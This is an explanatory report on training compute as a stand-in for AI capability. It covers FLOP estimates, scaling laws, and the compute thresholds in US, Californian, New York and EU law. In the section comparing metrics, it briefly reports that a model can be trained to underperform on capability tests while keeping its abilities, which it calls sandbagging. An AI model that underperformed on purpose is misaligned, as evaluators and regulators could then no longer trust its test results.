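# Training Compute as a Stand-In for AI Capability in Law and Policy

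## What training compute measures and why it stands in for capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Policymakers in the European Union and the United States have used it to decide which models to regulate. They are mainly worried about a small group of very capable models that might help someone break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. A law aimed at these models has to define them, but capability is hard to measure, and test results vary a good deal with who runs the test and how. Operations are easier to count, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Policymakers have therefore used compute as a stand-in, hoping that it tracks capability closely enough. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one of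 10²⁶.

Training compute is a proxy that people measure in place of what matters to them. How well it works depends on what is counted and on a series of loose correlations between the count and the harm.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps such as additions or multiplications on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations over the whole training process, and warn against confusing it with the speed of a chip, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, and the chip's speed to the speed of the car. A modest cluster of chips running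 for a year can perform as many operations as a large one running for a month, and the two count the same under a compute threshold.

One way to calculate the total is from the hardware. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, as Heim and Koessler calculate. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in a week would take about 53,000 A100s. Real training runs need more because chips rarely sustain their rated speed, so this method also requires knowing what share of that speed the chips achieved.

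The other way starts from the model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts. Its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, then training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) shows where the six comes from. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula leaves out a smaller amount of computation that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once.

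*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, reports that Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure Meta reported. That is nearly four times a threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of a threshold of 10²⁶. The rule also works for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10²³, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³.

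Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026) includes estimates for two models with 8 billion parameters each, one trained on a trillion tokens of text and the other on 36 trillion, so the second took about 36 times as much compute. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, which can be far below the advertised size.

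Most of these operations belong to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on worked examples, human preferences or tasks with checkable answers, to make it an assistant that can write code or use tools. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that post-training usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, and recommended leaving it out of the count. That was before developers came to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Once the model is in use, producing each answer also takes compute, but this stage, called inference, does not count towards training compute. A single inference uses far less compute than training.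 Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 × 10¹¹ operations for GPT-3, which means a trillion inferences would match its training run, though a popular service can run many times that number.

### Scaling laws

The technical case for using compute as a proxy for capability rests on the observation that models trained with more compute generally predict text better. Researchers score a pretrained model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one in twenty, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. The model's overall loss is the average across many tokens. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. A loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, which is equivalent to guessing at random among twenty candidates.

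A scaling law is an equation that relates loss to the resources that went into training. Kaplan and colleagues trained a wide range of language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell as a power of compute:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text divides into tokens. The exponent determines how fast the loss falls, and it is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. On this curve a loss of 3.0 would drop to about 2.7, and the twenty candidates to about fourteen. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the compute. The returns were modest but steady, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. That steadiness made the finding useful, because a developer could train small models, fit the curve, and predict the loss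 of a much more expensive one.

The pure power law cannot be right all the way down, since it implies that loss approaches zero and no model can predict human writing perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten. Later researchers, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts, got a better fit by adding a constant, which gives the form

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

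where L∞ is the floor that no amount of compute gets below, A is a constant and α is the exponent. Different experimental set-ups yield different slopes, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the equation as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem. It describes one family of models, with one training recipe, over the range that someone has tested.

### From compute to risk

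Heim and Koessler's argument for a compute threshold links compute to risk through three correlations: compute correlates with loss (a model's error in predicting the next token), loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect and the errors compound, which is why they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk even though they defend its use.

The step from compute to loss is the best understood, but it holds only for a fixed way of training. Developers can spend the same compute on a large model and relatively little text or on a small model and a lot of text. The scaling law assumes they choose the best split, but they often have good reason not to. Meta trained its smaller Llama models for much longer than that optimum because a small model costs less to run afterwards. Better methods also lower the loss that a given amount of compute can reach. Cotra, Denain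 and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI had published for its own models and found loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under a power law, each further tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less, so either compute grew extraordinarily fast or something besides compute contributed. At Anthropic, at least, better methods seem to have contributed much of the improvement. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 scaling-law research with Jared Kaplan and now works at the company, credits much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

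The relationship between loss and capability is less regular. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, whereas a capability is the ability to do a particular thing, such as finding a flaw in software. Loss can improve smoothly while a test score stays near zero and then jumps. Some of these jumps result from how the test is scored. If only an exactly correct answer to a mathematics problem earns a mark, a model whose answers are getting steadily closer shows no progress until it gets one exactly right. On a few tasks, researchers have seen larger models do worse than smaller ones.

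Post-training weakens the link further, because it can make a pretrained model much more capable after its pretraining loss is fixed. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can match the effect of a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss a very good predictor of a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing similar losses for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, which would mean that nearly all of the progress in between came after pretraining. A change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens may have blurred that comparison. Ivanov, in *At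 fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, also found signs of progress that loss does not capture. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, Ivanov estimated that scores on a broad index of benchmarks rose about half as fast at equal loss as they did at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models.

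A model's capability only partly determines the risk it poses. A system that can find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and the balance between them may differ from one kind of software to another. Much also depends on how many people want to do harm, what other resources they have, and how well hospitals, power companies and governments cope when something goes wrong. Heim and Koessler point out that people rely more heavily on a more capable model, so its mistakes do more damage, but it may also make fewer of them. They knew of no data showing which effect is larger.

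### Verifiability and relevance

A measure that lawmakers use to decide who owes a duty should be verifiable and relevant. Verifiability is how well someone other than the developer can confirm the measurement, and relevance is how closely it tracks what the rule is meant to govern. A measure that is hard to verify invites disputes and evasion, and leaves honest companies unsure whether they are covered. If the measure is not very relevant, a regulator may enforce the rule perfectly and still supervise the wrong models.

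Training compute is easier to verify than loss, capability or risk. The company that rents out the chips knows how many it supplied and for how long, and can help confirm a total without seeing the model's design or its training text. To check a loss figure, someone has to run the model on text it wasn't trained on, and differences in tokens and data make scores hard to compare across developers. A capability test requires access to the finished model and skill in drawing out what it can do, and Heim and Koessler warn that a developer might be able to shift a model's score on a specific benchmark without changing its real abilities by much. An estimate of risk is even harder to confirm because it includes guesses about what strangers will do.

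The measures that are easiest to check tend to be the least relevant to harm, mostly because of timing. The operations that an outsider can count take place in a data centre, largely before anyone has used the model. Harm comes later, after post-training, tools, users and defences have each changed the outcome, so a measure taken before these changes cannot reflect them. For some products, a single measure is both easy to check and relevant to harm. A lorry's weight, for example, is easy to check and is also what wears out a bridge. Nobody has found such a measure for AI models, and proposals differ over whether to sacrifice ease of measurement or relevance, and by how much.

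Defenders of compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, would keep compute as a first filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention, and leave closer judgement to later tests. Advocates of capability thresholds would base duties on what a model can do when skilled testers examine it, regardless of how much compute it took to train. Supporters of entity-based rules would regulate developers by features such as revenue or research spending, to avoid having to distinguish between models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for pretraining loss as a common measure across developers and a basis for shared safety standards.

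## How laws have used compute thresholds

Lawmakers have used training compute thresholds in two ways. In the American laws, duties apply to models above the threshold and not to those below it, however capable they turn out to be. Under the EU's AI Act, duties depend on capability, and exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model is capable enough for them to apply.

### Executive Order 14110

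President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Pistillo and colleagues describe it as the first working example of a compute threshold. It targeted "dual-use foundation models", defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and carrying out powerful cyberattacks.

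That definition rests mostly on capability, so a company could not have used a simple count to tell whether a model met it. The order therefore left the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, and it set interim ones. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations in general, and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins.

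The first general compute threshold came with a separate one for biological models, set a thousand times lower because these models are much smaller than leading language models but more closely tied to one particular hazard. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, well above the biological threshold and far below the general one.

A company training a model above either threshold had to tell the federal government its training plans, who held the model's parameters, how it protected them from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to get a model to do harm. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second, the rated speed of about 320,000 A100s. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. The order did not require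 permission to train or release a model. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had replaced the interim thresholds with a final rule.

### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its definition of a "covered model" kept the threshold of more than 10²⁶ training operations and added a requirement that those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

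The bill's $100 million threshold would have mattered more over time. Spending $100 million on 10²⁶ operations works out to a dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, and an A100 at its rated speed performs slightly more than 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. Once computing cost less than a dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, a developer could have passed 10²⁶ operations and stayed outside the bill until it had spent $100 million.

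The bill also addressed companies that build on someone else's model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model, while fine-tuning it with fewer would have created a "derivative" of the original.

The bill required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and make sure they could shut it down completely. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required a yearly outside audit.

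Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Much of his veto message was about what he presented as the central question, whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

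The first complaint is about models that a compute threshold misses, and Executive Order 14110 had already addressed one group of them by setting a lower threshold for biology models. The second applies to almost any rule that regulates models instead of uses. It would apply to a capability test too, because a model that can help build a weapon may still be used almost entirely for harmless tasks such as writing emails.

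Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the same compute threshold, defining a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law replaces the $100 million cost test with two tiers of developers based on revenue.

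Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

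SB 53 does little to meet Newsom's first objection. Like SB 1047, it does not cover small, specialised models, and the legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The biggest change is the lighter burden on developers, who mainly have to publish and report information under SB 53, whereas SB 1047 could have kept a model off the market. Including a harmless model by mistake is therefore less serious under the newer law, but leaving out a dangerous one is as serious as before.

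Like small specialist models, some of Anthropic's leading 2026 models fall below 10²⁶ operations, so a model can be among the world's best without being a "frontier model" under California law. A developer that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but it must publish the transparency report only for models above the threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York adopted California's definition after starting with a more elaborate one. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute, much like SB 1047.

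The original text also covered models made by distillation, which means using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the cost threshold for these models was $5 million. A distilled model can have much of a frontier model's skill with a small fraction of the compute, so this clause partly addressed the objection in Newsom's veto. A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

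Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a frontier model is now a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, a test that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as identical to the one in California's SB 53. MultiState reports that the final act also follows California on which models it covers. California has no separate rule for distilled models, so the amendments made New York's law consistent with California's but removed its only provision aimed at capable models trained with little compute.

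As in California, the fuller duties fall on the large developers, which must establish and publish safety protocols. The act addresses catastrophic risk, including a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York. Morrison Foerster reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

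Federal law could displace both state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* pointed to a recent executive order in which President Trump sought to limit state regulation of AI. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. At the end of March 2026, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* still described states as leading AI regulation in the absence of federal legislation.

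### The EU AI Act, step by step

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) uses compute at two levels. The lower level helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose", and so whether its provider (the company that puts it on the EU market) has basic duties such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicative threshold of 10²³ operations for models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

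The Commission equates this amount of compute with a model of one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the 6 × N × D rule, the dataset would have to be about 17 trillion tokens, which is very large for a model of that size. The threshold is only a guide, because a model above it may be too narrow to count as general-purpose and a model below it may be general enough. The guidelines that set the threshold are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

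The higher threshold applies to the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". It targets "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. That definition does not include compute, but one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, does. The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes cumulative training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force.

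Under Article 51, a model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. Either it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The compute threshold is part of the first route. Article 51(2), as published in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. Pistillo and colleagues note that this total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, provided the work is meant to improve the model before deployment. The European Commission cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training a model at this threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

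A model such as Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below every general threshold in the American laws. Europe's threshold is ten times lower, which is easier to defend there than it would be in California, because a provider in Europe can argue that its model should be exempt despite exceeding the threshold.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the first condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. Since a provider can estimate compute in advance, the deadline may fall before training has finished. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not well enough supported.

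The Commission reads this right of rebuttal fairly generously. Its FAQ says a provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. More providers should be able to make the first argument over time, because the standard in Article 3(64) rises whenever someone releases a stronger model, while the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until the Commission uses its power to change it. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train might have been among the best in 2023 and be well behind in 2026, but the presumption would still apply to it.

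A provider must still meet its duties while the Commission considers its argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that waits for an answer before complying takes a considerable risk.

The Commission may also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Annex XIII, it must consider compute, the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* sets out. It must also consider the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, and its reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in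 the Union have access to the model, regardless of how it was trained.

The European Commission has indicated that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ explains how designation works but gives no example of a model designated this way.

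This second route addresses the problem that Newsom raised. It can bring a small but dangerous model under the European rules, provided that someone notices the model and the Commission can justify designating it. As worded, Article 52 also requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, whether or not it passed 10²⁵. But in the FAQ, the Commission ties notification to the compute threshold and presents designation as the way to deal with models below it. Providers can therefore be expected to watch the compute threshold, even though the legal test is capability.

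Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic-risk status to evaluate them using standardised protocols, including adversarial testing. According to the Commission's FAQ, providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Open-source models are not exempt. These obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

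Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold for modifications of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, close to a third of its threshold for original models. Because the European threshold rises with the original model's training compute, the same amount of extra training can create duties for a company that modifies one model but not for a company that modifies a larger one.

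The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, left this system in place and did not alter Article 3(64), Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that depends largely on a system's purpose, such as recruitment or use in a medical device. The most closely related change concerns the codes of practice that providers can use to show compliance. The Commission can no longer approve such a code through a formal implementing act, but providers may still rely on one it has assessed as adequate.

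### The thresholds compared

| Instrument | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Role of compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, security and red-team results | Interim definition | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and a compute cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, assessment before release, yearly audit | Definition, combined with cost | Vetoed September 2024 |
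| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports; also a published risk framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Definition, with revenue setting the upper tier | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Transparency and safety duties; fuller ones if revenue exceeds $500 million | Definition, with revenue setting the upper tier | Takes effect January 2027 |
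| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Rebuttable presumption; the Commission can designate models below the line | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ and the ability to generate language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Non-binding indication | Duties apply since August 2025 |

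## The case for compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that even a crude proxy is good enough for choosing which models to examine more closely, as long as capability tests and risk assessments determine which safeguards those models need. Heim and Koessler call this use of compute an "initial filter". Regulators would use it to identify models that might cause large-scale harm, and the companies training those models would have to spend money investigating the risk. Pistillo and colleagues likewise describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

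Heim and Koessler think it is misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because the two serve different purposes. They would also keep compute out of most AI law. Bias in hiring software depends on how an employer uses a model, and copyright problems can arise with a model of any size. They would not make liability for harm depend on compute either, though Pistillo and colleagues think a court might treat it as one sign that a developer should have foreseen the harm.

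The filter is meant for dangers that nobody has yet seen in a general-purpose model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, calls these "anticipated" risks and gives the example of a model that significantly helps an amateur build a biological weapon. At the time, the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so a new danger seemed likely to appear first in the largest training runs. If tests on one generation of large models found nothing alarming, regulators could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. The article does not address what to do when smaller models later acquire the same abilities.

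### Six tests for a metric

Heim and Koessler compare possible metrics on six properties. A metric should track risk, be easy to measure and be hard to circumvent. Developers should know its value before training, outsiders should be able to check it, and it should track the cost of development, so that the burden falls on companies that can afford it.

Effective compute is a metric that adjusts training compute for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer doubles its training compute and also adopts a method that needs half as much compute to reach the same performance, its effective compute quadruples.

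Heim and Koessler's scores for three of the metrics are as follows.

| Test | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium |
| Hard to circumvent | High | Low to medium | Medium |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No |
| Checkable from outside | High | Medium | Medium |
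| Tracks cost | High | Medium to high | Medium to high |

Two researchers made these judgements in 2024 and call them a first pass. Training compute scores lowest for tracking risk and best on everything else. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release would care mostly about the first row. The other rows matter more to a regulator deciding which of several hundred models to examine, because it needs a metric that it can apply to all of them early and cheaply.

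Compute gets its score for circumvention because using less of it with a given method produces a worse model, so a developer that stays below the threshold gives up some of the capability it wanted. Test results are easier to manipulate. The developer can choose favourable tests, or train the model to do badly on tests while keeping its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Better algorithms let a developer keep a model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler count this as ordinary progress, not circumvention, but a regulator misses the model either way. Pistillo and colleagues also mention deliberate evasion, such as training several models that each fall below the threshold and combining their outputs, or moving the training to a country with looser rules.

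Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million. They assume an Nvidia H100 chip costs $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and they count only the final large training run, not staff or earlier experiments. Even at this low estimate, a threshold of 10²⁶ would spare almost every university and start-up. That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, and they cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every two years.

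Effective compute, which looks like a compromise between the other two metrics, depends on what counts as the same performance. If performance is measured by loss, effective compute is no more closely tied to harm than training compute is. Using a set of benchmarks instead gives it the benchmarks' weaknesses. Heim and Koessler hope that effective compute might one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but they advise regulators not to use it yet, because there is no standard method for calculating it and outsiders lack the necessary access.

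Some other metrics track risk more closely but become available too late. The number of people using a model is a good guide to how much damage its mistakes could do, but nobody knows that number before release, and it doesn't help regulators anticipate harm from a stolen model. Actual harm is the most relevant measure, but regulators can count it only after they have failed to prevent it.

### Cheap duties for crude measures

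Heim and Koessler's main rule is that cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. A company loses some staff time if it must notify a regulator about a harmless model, but it loses the product if it must withhold that model. Compute can therefore justify notification and testing, while restrictions on release should wait for evidence about the model itself. Heim and Koessler add that, other things being equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold.

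They allow some precautions on the basis of compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. For example, a developer might have to protect a large model against theft during training and relax that protection after a reassuring evaluation. They also make an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a handful of rich companies. One of their examples is a rule requiring the largest cloud providers to check who their customers are.

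Regulators in other fields already use simple measures as a first filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then studies the site in depth. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they pose. The user count determines which platforms must do the assessment, and some of them may turn out to be fairly harmless.

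Executive Order 14110 fitted the rule well, since it mostly required reports. Heim and Koessler think that the EU's AI Act mostly fits too, though its duty to reduce systemic risks appears to go further than compute alone can justify. They suggest that the codes of practice could solve this by tying safeguards to the results of evaluations. The right to argue that a model poses no systemic risk also helps, because a provider can use it when the compute threshold wrongly flags a model.

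The Californian laws fit the rule less well. SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements were heavy ones to base on a crude measure. SB 53's lighter reporting duties fit better, but a developer cannot avoid them by showing that its model is harmless.

### Duties that begin before the model exists

Some duties need to start before there is a model to test. A thief can copy a model's parameters as soon as training has produced something useful, so security has to be in place during the training run. Building that security takes time, and a company that waited for a worrying test result before hiring staff for it would be too late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from the company's own models, estimated that its stricter security standard would require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related work.

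Compute gives the necessary warning because developers have to plan its use in advance. A leading model can require tens of thousands of chips, and no company commits that many without estimating how long it will need them. The AI Act's early notification duty relies on this planning. Providers allocate compute before training starts, so they can know before it ends whether a model will cross the threshold, according to a recital quoted by Pistillo and colleagues. Capability forecasts are much less dependable, and Heim and Koessler point to wide disagreement among forecasters.

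A developer could instead test the model repeatedly during training and stop if it becomes too capable for the security around it. Anthropic planned to do this if an existing model needed the stricter security standard and the company could not yet provide it. The company would monitor any new model in training and pause once it was about as capable as the existing one. This approach relies on direct evidence of capability, but pausing leaves expensive chips idle, and by then the company has a second model that it cannot adequately protect.

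### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how much a filter can save. Suppose developers produce 500 new models a year, ten of which deserve scrutiny. A full evaluation costs $1 million and always identifies such a model correctly. Requiring an evaluation of every model would cost $500 million a year, while requiring one only for the 25 models above a compute threshold would cost $25 million.

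In the first version of the example, compute tracks risk closely and nine of the ten models are above the threshold. In the second, only five are.

| Approach | Models tested | Total cost | Found | Missed | Cost per model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 500 | $500 million | 10 | 0 | $50 million |
| Test above the threshold, nine of ten there | 25 | $25 million | 9 | 1 | $2.8 million |
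| Test above the threshold, five of ten there | 25 | $25 million | 5 | 5 | $5 million |

If nine of the ten are above the threshold, the filter saves 95% of the cost and misses one model. Testing the other 475 models would cost $475 million and find only that one. Their developers would also be the least able to pay. At Heim and Koessler's prices, training a model with 10²⁴ operations takes about $700,000 of compute, so the $1 million evaluation in this example would cost more than the training. Transformer makes the same point about real tests, arguing that requiring full evaluations of every new model would ruin many start-ups and entrench the largest companies.

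If only five of the ten models that matter are above the threshold, the filter costs the same as before and its cost per model found still looks low, but it misses the other five. Testing the 475 models below the threshold would find them, at a cost of $95 million each.

Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how likely a missed model is to cause damage, and how much. Suppose a missed model could cause $500 million of damage, SB 1047's figure for critical harm from a cyberattack, and an evaluation would prevent it. Testing everything then pays for itself only if the chance of that damage is at least 95% in the first version, or 19% in the second. If the possible damage is $10 billion, those figures drop to about 5% and 1%. The case for the filter therefore weakens quickly if the number of dangerous models below the threshold rises or if the harm they could do is very large.

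The example also makes the filter look better than it should, because the only alternative it includes is a full evaluation. A regulator could give the 475 smaller models a quick automated test and examine closely only those that did well. At an invented price of $20,000 a model, the quick tests would cost $9.5 million. They would make mistakes too, but they would give the regulator some information about models that a compute threshold would leave untested.

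### Effective compute as a trigger for testing

AI companies have used a similar two-stage design to decide when to retest their own models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that effective compute could be useful in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, since a company has data about its own methods that a regulator lacks.

Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, began with a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one the company had examined in full. A model qualified if its effective compute, as measured by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, had grown at least fourfold. It also qualified if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated since the last full assessment, because the company had no good way to convert those improvements into effective compute. If neither condition applied, the policy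 required no further testing, though the executive responsible for the policy could still order it.

A fourfold increase in compute is fairly modest. It lowers loss by about 7% on the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. That growth alone would have triggered a full assessment roughly once a year, and better algorithms would have triggered it sooner.

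The full assessment took much more work. Staff had to describe how someone might misuse the model, test whether it had the necessary skills, and try to get its best performance through fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also had to forecast how much better it might do before the next round. If the company could not show that the model was safely below its capability thresholds, it would apply the stricter safeguards as though the model had crossed them. The company therefore used effective compute to decide when to run the full assessment, then chose safeguards based on the results.

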